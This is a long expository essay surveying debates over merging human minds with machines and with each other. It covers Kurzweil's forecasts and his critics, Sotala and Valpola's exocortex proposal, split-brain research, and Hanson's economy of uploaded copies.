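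6. The universe wakes up: intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy so that they compute as well as physics allows.

Each of the four past stages on the list led to the next, but that does not make a fifth inevitable. Kurzweil's case for the fifth relied on accelerating change, specifically exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every ten years, which would make it twice the 2000 rate after one decade, four times after two, and 1,024 times after ten. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at the 2000 rate, which fits his figure of about twenty thousand. If the rate instead rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years.

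Kurzweil thought information technology was growing faster still. Its power for a given price was doubling about every year, and he expected the doubling to speed up as the industry attracted more money. He warned that people underestimate such growth because little seems to happen at first. In his parable, the lily pads on a lake double every few days. The owner thinks it safe to go on holiday when they cover less than one per cent of the water, but seven doublings later they have covered the lake and killed his fish.

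Kurzweil expected the merger to happen inside the brain, where billions of nanobots, robots small enough to travel through capillaries, would exchange signals with neurons, create virtual reality from within the nervous system and add to the person's intelligence. The artificial part of the mind would at least double in power every year, while the biological part stayed the same. If the artificial part began with a thousandth of the biological part's power, it would match the biological part in about ten years and be a thousand times as powerful after twenty. Kurzweil expected people to become mostly artificial gradually, though he thought it would also become possible to scan and upload a brain. Once human and machine intelligence had made the best use of nearby matter, it would spread outwards at up to the speed of light, or faster if that limit had exceptions.

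### What the 2024 book kept and changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the six epochs and his two best-known dates. He predicts that by 2029 an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which human judges question an AI and some people by text and try to tell which is the AI. He expects the singularity around 2045.

He narrowed the definition, writing that people will merge with AI and give themselves millions of times the computing power of their biology, and that "this event is what I mean by the Singularity". He was also more specific about the connection, predicting that during the 2030s people will link the upper levels of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to further layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. He still included nanobots in his plans, and *New Book*, a blog post that reproduces part of a review, quotes him as writing that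 "the long-term goal is nanorobots". By 2026 he was working with a company that develops brain interfaces.

By Kurzweil's own figures, computing power per dollar grew exponentially after 2005, but the doubling time did not shorten as he had expected. He reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power some eighteen years later. That is a doubling every sixteen months, which is the rate he now gives. A doubling every year would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 262,000. Hanson had raised a related doubt in 1998, when he pointed out that computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without making chips improve any faster, because the design problems had grown harder too.

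Kurzweil's forecasts about AI have done better than his forecasts about brains. The same review says that his date of 2029 for a machine that can convincingly impersonate a person "now may seem conservative." But in 2005 he also expected scientists to understand every region of the human brain in detail within two decades, and that deadline has passed without their doing so. AI researchers could make rapid progress without that understanding, but extending a particular person's neocortex may require it.

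### One mind or many enlarged ones

The merger Kurzweil describes joins people to machines one person at a time, though he often writes as if it would end in a single mind, with "our intelligence" filling the universe and the universe waking up. Ana and Ben would each get their own layers of virtual neurons. If they rented them from the same data centre, the artificial parts of their minds would share hardware, but Ana would have no more access to Ben's quarrel with his brother than she has now. In the imaginary conversations that end the first chapter of the 2005 book, speakers from 2048 and 2104 still have names and interrupt each other.

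In one passage he goes further, writing that two machines, or a million, can "join together to become one and then become separate again", or even do both at the same time. He adds that people call this falling in love, but that their biological ability to do it is fleeting and unreliable. He is describing machines, but if the artificial part of Ana is a thousand times as powerful as her brain, she is mostly machine and could presumably do it too. His scheme would therefore let people link their minds or merge them into one, temporarily or permanently. The most natural reading is that there would be many enlarged minds, which could combine when they liked.

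Ana and Ben might still become more alike. If one company supplies the same AI to everyone, and the AI part of each mind does nearly all of the thinking, they could come to agree about almost everything without sharing any memories. How far they remained different people would depend on how much the AI part learned from each of them and how much was built in. Kurzweil expects people to have more freedom to change themselves, which could make them less alike.

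Kurzweil also discusses people who refuse to merge. Molly, a character who speaks from 2004, suspects that if she stays biological she will be wasting matter that could run a billion faster copies of her, and that there will be "a lot of pressure to go over to the other side". Kurzweil replies that the whole biosphere uses less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so the enlarged minds can leave it alone and lose very little, and that they will revere their biological heritage. Molly is not much comforted, since people also say they value the rainforest. Kurzweil's arithmetic shows that preserving her would take few resources, but the enlarged minds might still not bother, and she would still be under pressure to keep up with her enhanced neighbours.

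### What cheaper computing does not supply

Cheaper computing alone will not connect computers to brains, even if the trend lasts as long as Kurzweil expects. An interface needs devices that can reach a great many neurons without harming them, and its designers have to know which signals to send to which cells. Vinge had seen in 1993 that the number of receivers was only part of the problem. Faster chips can process the signals once they arrive, but they don't make brain tissue heal faster or shorten a trial that has to show an implant is safe for ten years.

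Kurzweil's best reply to these problems is that superhuman AI will help engineer the interfaces, as he predicts in the 2024 book. It might well find designs that no human would think of, and it could reduce the number of trials by predicting which devices will fail. This makes his case much stronger than one based only on extrapolating the price of chips. But his case now depends on AI surpassing people before the merger begins, and such an AI would not need human brains to think. By Kurzweil's estimate, the artificial part of a merged mind would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, so the brain would contribute less than a tenth of one per cent of the total.

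The reasons to merge would therefore have to come mainly from people. Kurzweil offers one when he writes that AI will become an extension of ourselves instead of a competitor. Ana may want to understand what the machines are doing, keep her job, or think thoughts that are now beyond her. If she can connect her brain to a computer safely, and if talking to an AI won't get her most of the same benefits, these are reasons to do it, but they aren't reasons to connect her brain to Ben's.

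## The first opponents and the case for the body, from 1999

Kurzweil's forecasts alarmed some computer experts. In the autumn of 1998, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met him in a hotel bar, where Kurzweil argued with the philosopher John Searle. As Joy remembered it, Kurzweil said that people were "going to become robots or fuse with robots or something like that", and Searle objected that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of conscious robots as science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of his next book, which made him more uneasy.

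Within four years Joy, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had each published a well-known attack on this kind of future. Their objections differed, and none of them wrote mainly about joining human minds. Their arguments still matter for merging, because it requires using technologies they feared or accepting ideas about people that they rejected.

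### Joy's case for giving technologies up

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine Wired, argued as follows.

1. Robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one robot can become many.
2. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. Knowledge alone will be enough to make these new things, so a small group or even one person could do it.
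3. A single accident or attack could therefore spread out of control and, at worst, destroy all life on Earth.
4. Defences would not be ready in time, or would be as dangerous as the threat.
5. People should therefore stop developing the most dangerous of these technologies, and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them.

Joy called this relinquishment. He cited as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. The treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons built on that decision. He admitted that inspectors would have a harder job this time, because private companies were doing most of the work and would want to keep their secrets.

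The argument applies to merging because Kurzweil's plan for it depends on nanobots. Joy thought nobody should pursue near-immortality without considering the added risk of extinction. He also doubted that the people who tried it would get what they wanted. If we download ourselves into our technology, he asked, what are the chances that we will still be ourselves, or even human? He thought it far more likely that a robot's existence would be nothing like a human one, but he gave little argument for this. His years of struggling with fragile software are a reason to expect early uploads to go wrong, but they don't show that a good upload of Ana would be someone else.

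Joy told his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, about his worries, and Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. They probably would, but people can also get used to changes that leave them worse off. Brown and Duguid, in their response to Joy, recalled the futurists of the 1950s who promised a nuclear plant in every home when industrial reactors were barely past the design stage. Joy's timing looks poor now. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, and nobody has built one that could do what he feared.

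Bostrom later gave a better reply, that governments can regulate weapons strictly and still encourage medical uses of the same science. Joy had anticipated this and objected that these technologies don't divide neatly into military and commercial ones. But his first premise doesn't apply to an electrode that a surgeon puts into Ana's brain, because it can't copy itself, whereas anyone with an upload's file and enough computers could make a million copies.

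### Lanier on software and people

Later the same year, in *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) thought Joy had been too ready to believe Kurzweil. He called a set of six beliefs "cybernetic totalism". They begin with the idea that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality and that people are no more than such patterns, and end with a forecast that computers will transform life and matter, perhaps in 2020.

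He disputes the forecast by arguing that the transformation requires computers that can redesign themselves, and manage bodies and materials, with very little human help. This takes excellent software as well as fast chips, but he says software had improved far more slowly than chips. He concludes that faster chips alone will not bring the transformation about.

Lanier supported the second premise with an example from his own laptops. Around 1990, a program took an hour to index his files. Ten years later, on a far faster machine, the job took all night. Mathematics explains part of the slowdown. If the work grows with the square of the number of files, a hundred times as many files means ten thousand times the work, and a computer a hundred times as fast will take a hundred times as long. He also thought that the parts of a system that change quickly can't change very much. Germs, for example,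 adapt quickly to a new drug but would take ages to evolve into owls.

He did expect some people to live almost for ever. He thought bad software would keep life-extending treatment expensive, so only the very rich would get it. By the middle of the century, they might effectively be a different species.

Kurzweil answered in *One Half an Argument* on Edge, the website that had published the manifesto. He accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people absorbed in today's difficulties to miss where their field is going. In 1985, he wrote, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. A project that began at that pace and doubled its output every year would finish in its fourteenth year.

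The genome example suits Kurzweil's argument because doing more of the same work eventually completes a genome, while Lanier argued that complex software isn't like that. But Lanier also said that people had given no evidence that they could write software able to design its own successors. AI systems now write and repair large programs, so this part of his case is much weaker than it was in 2000, though a living brain may still be harder for them to manage than code.

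Lanier also argued, in *You Are Not a Gadget* (Lanier, 2010), that the bits in a computer mean nothing until somebody interprets them. A virtual bullet, unlike a real one, exists only if a person recognises it as a picture of a bullet. He concluded that information depends on people who have experiences, so it can't take their place. Anyone who hopes to become immortal as an upload has to believe that information is "real and alive", which Lanier regarded as a religious belief.

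An advocate of uploading can accept most of this. A file of Ana's brain on a disk may mean nothing by itself. But the upload is that file running, with its parts acting on each other as her neurons did, and a functionalist thinks this activity would have experiences without an interpreter, as Ana's brain does. The virtual bullet is not a counterexample, because nobody thought it had experiences. Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that experience is real and important. He added that no instrument could detect it without philosophical assumptions built in, so measurement alone cannot settle whether computers can be conscious. Lanier had written in 2000 that whether to treat computers as beings that deserve empathy is ultimately a matter of faith, and that he chose not to.

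His stronger argument was that people can make a machine look human by expecting less of humans. He observed that Americans borrow money they don't need so that they look good to the simple programs that rate their credit. A computer might likewise pass the Turing test because the judge has sunk to its level. Ana's friends could accept a poor upload of her if they were already used to knowing her mostly through short messages.

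Lanier also thought that something like merging had already begun, without brain surgery. Websites combined fragments from anonymous people, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly looked forward to combining all books into one, with no need for authors. "The digital hive is growing at the expense of individuality," Lanier wrote. People who use such websites keep their separate minds, but if they stop caring who wrote what, they may also care less whether an individual writer like Ana still exists.

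### Fukuyama's human nature and Bostrom's reply

Fukuyama (2002), in *Our Posthuman Future*, was mainly concerned with drugs and genetic engineering. He believed that revolutionaries from France to Cambodia had tried to remake society on a false picture of human nature and had failed at terrible cost. He feared that biology would give their successors much better tools. His central argument would cover any technology that changes what people are like:

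1. Equal rights rest on a nature that all human beings share, however much they differ in looks or intelligence.
2. Enhancement would change that nature, and the rich would be able to change theirs first.
3. Once people no longer have a common nature, equal rights have nothing to rest on.
4. Governments should therefore steer biotechnology towards therapy and away from redesigning people.

Thomas Jefferson wrote that nature did not make some people with saddles on their backs and others booted and spurred to ride them. Fukuyama borrowed the image to say that genetic engineers might one day make people that way.

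When the magazine Foreign Policy asked Fukuyama (2004) to name the world's most dangerous idea, he chose transhumanism, the movement for improving human capacities through technology. In his article, *Transhumanism*, he made the further argument that our good traits depend on our bad ones. He wrote that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and that people without a sense of exclusivity would not be loyal to those close to them. Altering one trait would therefore alter others unpredictably. This argument applies to merging more directly than anything he wrote about genes. If Ana and Ben became a single mind, merging would end any jealousy between them, but also any loyalty.

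Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, replied that Fukuyama's argument from equality assumes that humans share a special essence, that only beings with this essence deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would destroy it. He doubted the first claim because the human gene pool is always changing, and he thought the second was plainly wrong. If a visitor from space were conscious and able to act morally, he argued, nobody would deny her moral standing because she wasn't human. Fukuyama could rescue the second claim by defining the essence broadly, as the capacity to act morally, but better memory and longer life would not take that capacity away. Bostrom added that democracies hold people to be equal before the law, not equal in ability.

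This is a strong reply, and Fukuyama has since conceded part of it. He had called the bundle of traits that gives humans their dignity "Factor X". In a later interview, Walker's *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he said his dog might well have some of these traits, and that Neanderthals would pose "a real problem" for his theory. But he still thought beings with different moral capacities would end up with different rights, a prediction about politics that a definition can't refute. His line between therapy and redesign is also hard to draw. Ritalin, his own example, helps some children who can't function without it, but doctors also prescribe it to many who are merely restless.

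*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) separated the fear that becoming posthuman would degrade people from the fear that posthumans would attack everyone else. To answer the first, Bostrom distinguished dignity as a basic moral status from dignity as a kind of excellence that people have in varying degrees. He saw no reason why a posthuman should lack either. He also rejected the assumption that respect is in fixed supply, so that giving it to new beings would take it from infants or disabled people. Western societies had extended full status to women and to men without property, and nobody had lost theirs as a result.

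In response to the fear of violence, he said he expected a continuum of people with different enhancements rather than two hostile species. The tallest ninety per cent of the population could already gang up and kill the shortest tenth, but they don't do so. Good laws and institutions keep the peace among people of very unequal strength, and he preferred relying on these and on rules against specific harms to imposing broad bans on enhancement.

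The comparison with height is much more reassuring about individuals who improve themselves than about linked minds. A thousand linked minds might have a common purpose and a special way to coordinate, which tall people lack. Bostrom allowed for something like this case when he wrote that the creator of any being able to take over the planet must first make sure that it has humane inclinations. Equality before the law also depends on counting people. If Ana and Ben merge into a single mind, a court would have to decide whether it has one vote or two, and nothing in the paper would help the court decide.

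### De Garis's three camps

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, expected these disagreements to end in war. An early statement of his view, which *Artilects & stuff* quotes, divides humanity into two camps over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects vastly more capable than people. The contents page of de Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, a draft of the book he published in 2005, lists a chapter for each camp. *The Coming Artilect War* (2012), an article in his voice, describes three:

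- Cosmists want to build artilects, and see the work almost as a religion in which people make gods.
- Terrans want nobody to build them, because artilects might decide to wipe people out.
- Cyborgists want to become artilects themselves by adding machine parts to their bodies and brains.

The conflict arises because the Terrans want the risk of extinction to be zero, which requires that nobody ever build an artilect. The Cosmists can't offer a smaller or slower project as a compromise, because it would still carry some risk. The Cyborgists can't offer a compromise either, since a sufficiently enhanced human would be just as dangerous as a machine. According to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, de Garis predicted that the Terrans would go to war with both groups in the second half of this century, and that billions of people might die.

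Few people demand zero risk of anything, however, and de Garis didn't fit neatly into his own scheme, since he wrote that he was a Cosmist in private but had mixed feelings in public. The larger problem is that the camps sort people by their attitude to godlike machines, from which we can infer little about their attitude to anything more modest. Suppose Ana has an implant that controls a tremor. She is part machine, so the word "cyborg" fits her, but she may not want to become an artilect and may be horrified by the idea of sharing her memories with Ben. Fukuyama would approve of her implant but oppose almost everything the Cyborgists hope for. Lanier loved working with computers but rejected the singularity. Someone else might happily upload but insist on keeping their mind separate from everyone else's. None of these people fits a camp, and there may be enough of them to prevent the war.

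### Information without a body

In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles questioned Moravec's assumption that a mind could leave its body and remain the same. She described the brain surgery he had imagined as a nightmare and asked how intelligent people had come to believe this was possible.

Part of her answer lies in the mathematics of communication. In the 1940s the engineer Claude Shannon measured the information in a message by how improbable it was, so that a message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. One of eight equally likely messages carries three bits, whether it arrives by telegraph or on paper. Shannon deliberately left out the medium and the meaning, which made the measure useful to telephone engineers. Hayles argued that others later treated information as though it needed no medium at all, and then came to think of human beings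 as this kind of information.

Hayles was right that information always has some physical form. But an upload has one too, the computer it runs on, so her argument doesn't rule out moving a mind from one medium to another. It does mean Moravec has to show that nothing important depends on the old medium. His surgeon can't show this with the test button, because the patient presses it while their heart, lungs and glands are all still working, and the body dies only after the last test. Hayles hoped people would use information technology while accepting that they are mortal and have bodies.

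### What a brain in a vat would need

Philosophers have long imagined a brain living without its body. *Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2012) discusses a version in which surgeons remove your brain, float it in a vat of nutrients and wire it to a supercomputer that stimulates it exactly as your body used to. Your mental life is supposed to continue as before. Cosmelli, a cognitive scientist, and Thompson, a philosopher, asked what such a vat would have to do.

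Keeping the brain alive is already difficult. It needs a constant supply of oxygen and glucose at the right temperature, with more going to its busier regions. The brain also regulates the heart, breathing and digestion, and constantly receives signals about their state. When Ana stepped into her cold lake, she gasped and her heart raced, and feeling this was part of how the cold felt to her. Her adrenal glands also released hormones into her blood. Hormones reach many parts of the brain at once and can alter mood and attention for hours, so wires attached to the ends of her nerves would not reproduce them.

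The vat must also respond to what the brain does. If Ana tries to turn her head, she expects the view to move, so a recording of yesterday's signals would be wrong within a second. The computer would have to work out the effect of every attempted movement and send back the right sights, sounds and muscle sensations. Other people are harder still, because they react to her face and voice and she reacts to them. She learned to speak through thousands of such exchanges. The vat would have to let her meet real people or imitate them very well.

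Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, concluded that a vat that could do all this would be "a surrogate body". They called this the null hypothesis, the one to accept until somebody shows otherwise. Bernal's cylinder, for example, had artificial organs and limbs, which made it another body, though he thought of it as an escape from the body.

One might object that something the brain needs in order to run isn't necessarily part of the mind, just as a power station isn't part of the programs that run on its electricity. Thompson and Cosmelli replied, in effect, that body and brain are too entangled for anyone to explain consciousness from the neurons alone. Their reply is convincing for hormones and for feedback from movement, which shape experience from moment to moment, but less so for oxygen, which may only need to be present.

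### How much body does a mind need?

The case for the body can mean at least three things:

- Minds develop through bodies.
- Minds need some body, which could be artificial.
- Minds need a living body.

There is good evidence that the body matters in development. In a 1963 experiment, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in a kind of carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around and pulled the carousel, while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. The walkers learned to guide their paws by sight and avoid a steep drop, and the riders at first did not. To learn this, the kittens had to see the results of their own movements. This is no obstacle to uploading Ana, who grew up long ago, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to start a new mind in software without giving it anything to move.

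If a mind always needs some body, then Ana can't live as a brain model alone. Her engineers could give her a robot body, or a simulated body in a simulated world, and researchers have already done something similar with models of small animals' brains. The quality of the body would matter a great deal. A robot with cameras and arms would let her act and see the results, but unless something also models her heart, gut and glands, fear may no longer feel like much to her. Modelling them would make the upload more expensive, but there is no obvious reason it should be harder than modelling the brain. Advocates can accept that minds need bodies and still defend uploading, since Moravec's patient woke up in a new body.

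They can't concede that minds need a living body. A living body has to take in food and repair itself or it dies, and a computer simulation of digestion provides no nourishment. If consciousness depends on being alive, neither a simulated body, however detailed, nor an ordinary robot will do. Thompson and Cosmelli say that consciousness requires a living body, but their argument about the vat better supports the weaker claim that minds need some body, because the surrogate body it describes could be made of pumps and computers, with only the brain alive. Thompson and Cosmelli need a further reason to think that the brain must be alive too. All known minds have had both living bodies and living neurons, so we can't tell from them which features are essential.

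Even if minds need living bodies, some kinds of merger would still be possible. Ana and Ben could connect their brains through an interface, since both would keep their living bodies, as the Hogan twins do. They might become linked minds, or perhaps a single mind with two bodies. The requirement would rule out uploading minds to a data centre, where many people hope to live for billions of years.

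### A limit, or part of the person

Advocates mostly value the body for what it lets them do, and expect to find something better. Joy recalls Hillis saying that he liked his body well enough but would accept a silicon one if it let him live to 200. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil pointed out that people hardly identify with their toes, and even less with the contents of their intestines. Bostrom objects to the suffering that nature causes, including cancer, malaria and dementia, and wrote that if Mother Nature had been a real parent, she would be in jail for child abuse and murder.

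In a 2002 Christianity Today interview, *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama says that to flourish, "we have to live according to our nature", satisfying its deepest longings. In an extract from his book *Our Posthuman Future* on the website of its publisher, Macmillan, he discusses the citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, who are healthy and happy but no longer struggle, love or make difficult choices. Bostrom answers that Huxley's citizens are a poor guide to enhancement because their rulers have deliberately stunted them. That is true of the novel, but it doesn't show how much struggle a good life needs.

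Ana might partly agree with both men. She could be glad to lose the arthritis in her hands and still want the lake to be cold. A good simulation could give her a cold lake and let her turn off the cold whenever it hurt. Hillis would presumably count that as an improvement, but Ana might find that she no longer cared much about swimming across the lake.

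## How separate minds might be joined, and why competition might favour it, 2009 to 2012

In 2012 Sotala and Valpola, two computer scientists in Finland, asked how one person's mind could be joined to another's. Joy, Lanier and Fukuyama had not asked this when they argued about what machines and drugs might do to people. Sotala and Valpola wanted to show that merging is possible in principle, and they admitted to glossing over many details that only experiments could settle.

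Sotala and Valpola's main example of what people might gain is an economist who merges with a physicist. Suppose that noticing some connection between economics and physics takes deep knowledge of both. The two could find it by talking, but one of them would first have to suspect that a very long explanation was worth the trouble. In a merged mind, the physicist's knowledge would come up when it was relevant, as a person's own memories do. Sotala and Valpola also thought merging would help groups in which everyone leaves the work to everyone else, because the members would come to want the same thing.

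### Three ways to connect two minds

Surgeons might connect two brains directly, much as the corpus callosum, a thick band of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, joins the left and right hemispheres of one brain. Sotala and Valpola guessed that merging two people would take a similar number of connections, "probably at least millions". One well-known implant of the time had 96 electrodes, so even a million connections would have been a ten-thousandfold increase. Sotala and Valpola called this merely a question of scaling up and improving current techniques. That seems too optimistic, because someone would also have to decide which cell in one brain each fibre from the other should reach.

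The route they preferred uses an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that works with it the way the brain's own parts work with each other. Ana and Ben would each get one and grow used to it, and engineers would then link the two devices. If Ana's exocortex gradually took over from her ageing brain, this could also be a way to upload her, though engineers would have to replace the parts of her brain outside the cortex as well.

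The third route is to upload both people first. Once Ana's and Ben's brains run on the same computer, a programmer can connect one of her neurons to one of his as easily as connecting two of her own. This avoids surgery, but researchers would still have to work out which neurons to connect. Trial and error would be much easier, because they could test connections on copies and delete the failures, if the uploads agreed to that. Sotala and Valpola still expected the exocortex to come first, since patients need brain prostheses whether or not anybody wants to merge.

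### How a brain might absorb an exocortex

Their case for the exocortex depends on three assumptions about the cortex, the brain's outer layer. One is that all of it runs variations of the same basic algorithm, so engineers would not have to copy hundreds of different ones. When researchers reroute fibres from a young animal's eyes to the area that normally handles hearing, that area develops visual representations. Mice normally see with two colour pigments, but mice born with a gene for a third learn to use it. Adults can also adapt. People who wear a display that presses patterns onto the tongue at first feel a tickle, but eventually have something like sight.

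But adult brains are less flexible than young ones. An adult who loses the area that handles colour can stay colour-blind for life, while a small child with the same damage would probably recover. Sotala and Valpola attribute this difference to specialisation during life, not to different algorithms in different areas. Even if they are right, Ana's adult cortex has already specialised.

Sotala and Valpola also assume a theory of attention called biased competition. On this theory, each area of the cortex represents what best fits its main inputs, and when several interpretations fit, signals from neighbouring areas influence which one wins. Suppose Ana sees a dark shape at dusk that could be a bush or a dog. In her visual areas, the bush leads by 52 to 48. Then she hears a bark, and signals from her auditory areas add 10 to the dog's side, so the dog wins by 58 to 52. Signals from her visual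 areas then strengthen the dog interpretation elsewhere in the cortex, and soon most of the cortex represents a dog. Sotala and Valpola identify this agreement with attention. They think a stimulus gets into long-term memory only if the activity it causes spreads across the whole cortex, though they do not try to explain why any of this feels like something.

An exocortex would take part in this competition if it followed the same rules as the cortex and had enough connections for either to tip the balance in the other. A device that detected body heat, for example, might help Ana recognise a dog as much as a bark does. But the bark helps only because she learned long ago that barks go with dogs. Her cortex would have to learn what each new signal from the exocortex predicts, and the exocortex would have to learn the same about her cortex's signals. Sotala and Valpola expected this to take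 at least days, and more likely months or years.

The last assumption is that the cortex can move information from one area to another. New long-term memories form first in the hippocampus and gradually settle in the cortex without the person noticing. Sotala and Valpola inferred that Ana's memories could move into an exocortex in the same way. The inference is reasonable if the exocortex behaves enough like cortex, as the other two assumptions are supposed to guarantee.

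They also hoped for a standard interface between exocortices. Just as two strangers who both know English can talk when they first meet, two people who had learned the interface could immediately exchange sounds, images and whole episodes. This is hard because people learn words by pointing at things both speakers can see, and nobody can point at Ana's memory of the lake to check that Ben's device has translated it correctly.

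### One stream of attention or several

A person following the ball in a basketball game can fail to notice a man in a gorilla suit walking across the court. Sotala and Valpola thought a direct link between brains would leave this limit on attention in place. Representations would compete across both brains, producing a single mind with both sets of memories and one stream of attention. Like Ana alone, it could not think about the lake and a chess problem at once. If a surgeon later cut the link, two minds would probably return, and neither could look anything up in the other. Sotala and Valpola considered this a poor design because the minds could share only while they were one.

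In a brain, the activity that makes up one train of thought interferes with the activity that makes up another. An exocortex could keep the short-lived activity of Ana's thoughts separate from that of Ben's, while both used the same connection strengths between artificial neurons. Because those strengths store long-term memories, Ana could use anything Ben learned about chess. They would share memories but think separately, and could still have different aims, so they would be more closely joined than ordinary linked minds, but not a single mind.

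Sotala and Valpola say that the exocortex would combine the changes that each train of thought makes to the connections, but they don't explain how. If Ana's new habit weakens a connection that Ben's chess depends on, either Ana must lose some of the habit or Ben must lose some of his skill.

### Does cutting a brain in two make two minds?

Merging minds through direct links was predicted to work like split-brain surgery in reverse. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to control severe epilepsy, and Sotala and Valpola accepted the classic view that this leaves two conscious minds in one skull. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical experiment. The patient looks straight ahead while the word "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. Each side of the visual field goes to the opposite hemisphere, and in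 most people the left hemisphere controls speech. The patient reports seeing only "dog", but when asked to draw with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, draws a fire, never combining the two words into "hot dog".

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the two-minds reading in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients and confirmed that neither could compare something on the left with something on the right. But wherever an object appeared in the visual field, both patients could report its presence and location and, well above chance, identify it, whether they answered in words, with the left hand or with the right. On the classic view, the speaking half of the brain should have no information about objects on the left. Pinto's team concluded that the surgery splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

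Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, went back to one of these patients, DDC, and showed him pairs of simple shapes for about an eighth of a second. When the two shapes were on opposite sides, he did no better than guessing at whether they matched. Yet he was highly confident on 52 per cent of these trials, compared with only 21 per cent of the trials with both shapes on one side, which he could do. In a second experiment, a shape appeared first and then a symbol indicating what to do with it, and he could combine the two even when they were on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the surgery cut a fast, automatic route between the hemispheres but left a slow, deliberate one.

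Critics reply that one hemisphere may be cueing the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face. Pinto and colleagues consider this unlikely, because such a cue carries about one bit and most of their tasks needed more. Results from the newer patients favour the critics. Bekir and colleagues touched a finger on one hand and asked for the matching place on the other. Three people with a completely cut callosum got 3 out of 8, 4 out of 30 and 0 out of 3 right, though they did well when the touch and the answer involved the same hand. Some of these scores come from very few trials, and one of the three people did better than expected on other tests. *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review written jointly by researchers from both camps, concluded that the evidence could not yet show whether such a patient has one conscious mind or two, and left open the possibility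 of something in between, such as two minds that share some of their experiences.

So the premise behind the reverse split-brain prediction is unsettled, and the prediction is much weaker if Pinto is right. Neuroscience News' *Split Brain Does Not Lead to Split Consciousness* quotes him as saying that the separated hemispheres communicate at "perhaps 1 bit per second", less than people do in conversation. Conversation doesn't make Ana and Ben one person, so if one mind can survive on even less communication, something other than the callosum must hold it together, perhaps the deeper connections that surgeons leave intact. An artificial callosum might then let Ana and Ben communicate very well without making them one mind.

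If the classic view is right, merging is more plausible but still does not follow. The two hemispheres developed together in one body, whereas Ana's and Ben's brains developed separately and would still have two bodies to look after following the operation.

### How few fibres are enough?

A fourth patient in Bekir and colleagues' study suggests that 200 million fibres may be far more than a brain needs. His surgeon had meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped because an artery in the area was becoming dangerously congested, according to UCSB, where some of the researchers work. About a centimetre remained at the back. Researchers usually associate that part with vision, so they expected him to combine sights across the hemispheres but not touches. He passed every test, including matching all ten touches from one hand to the other. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction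 of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), a companion study, reached a similar conclusion from scans of his brain activity.

This result may not carry over to merging separate minds. The patient had an intact callosum for his first 22 years, and the researchers tested him about six years after the operation. Some earlier patients with similar remnants had specific problems when tested within months. His brain may have slowly reorganised itself around the remaining fibres, which would fit what Sotala and Valpola say about learning, but a small connection that keeps two long-connected hemispheres working together may be too small to join two separate minds. The arrangement of the fibres also matters, not just their number. *Parallel Wires*, a study of people and mice, found that visual fibres in the callosum run in separate streams for the two sides of the visual field.

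Bekir and colleagues suspect that integration breaks down below some threshold, because another patient who may have kept a smaller remnant did have problems. Koch also predicted a threshold when he imagined joining his brain to Egnor's. But the tests measure whether information gets across, so their results do not prove whether there is one conscious mind or two.

People born without a corpus callosum often show none of the usual signs of disconnection, probably because their brains compensate in other ways as they develop. Starting early seems to help a lot, but two adults joining their minds could not do so.

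The Hogan twins have been joined at the thalamus since before birth, so each has had her whole life to learn what the other's signals mean, but they still have separate likes and dislikes. This counts against the idea that any rich connection between brains will fuse two minds if it lasts long enough. It counts less against Sotala and Valpola, who place the competition for attention in the cortex, where the twins have no direct connection like the callosum. One pair can't settle the matter, but there may be others to learn from. Twins joined at the head are rare, but *Fetal MRI findings in conjoined twin pregnancies*, a medical review, cites a figure of about 30 per cent for how many of them have fused brain tissue.

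Zohny and Savulescu point out that an ordinary mind could count as a merger of "mini-minds" specialised for language, emotion, memory and so on. This makes merging seem less outlandish, although the mini-minds never had separate lives or friends and didn't have to give anything up.

### An economy of copies

Even if merging works, most people may not want it. According to the competition argument, their reluctance might make little difference in the long run.

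The argument builds on *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), in which Hanson supposed that engineers learn to copy brains into software before they can write a human-level AI. They could do this while understanding only small parts of the brain, much as a programmer can move a program to a new computer without knowing what it is for. Hanson then imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She is indifferent to having a double, so when somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees as long as the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. The offers continue until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest that any such upload will accept. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of one person.

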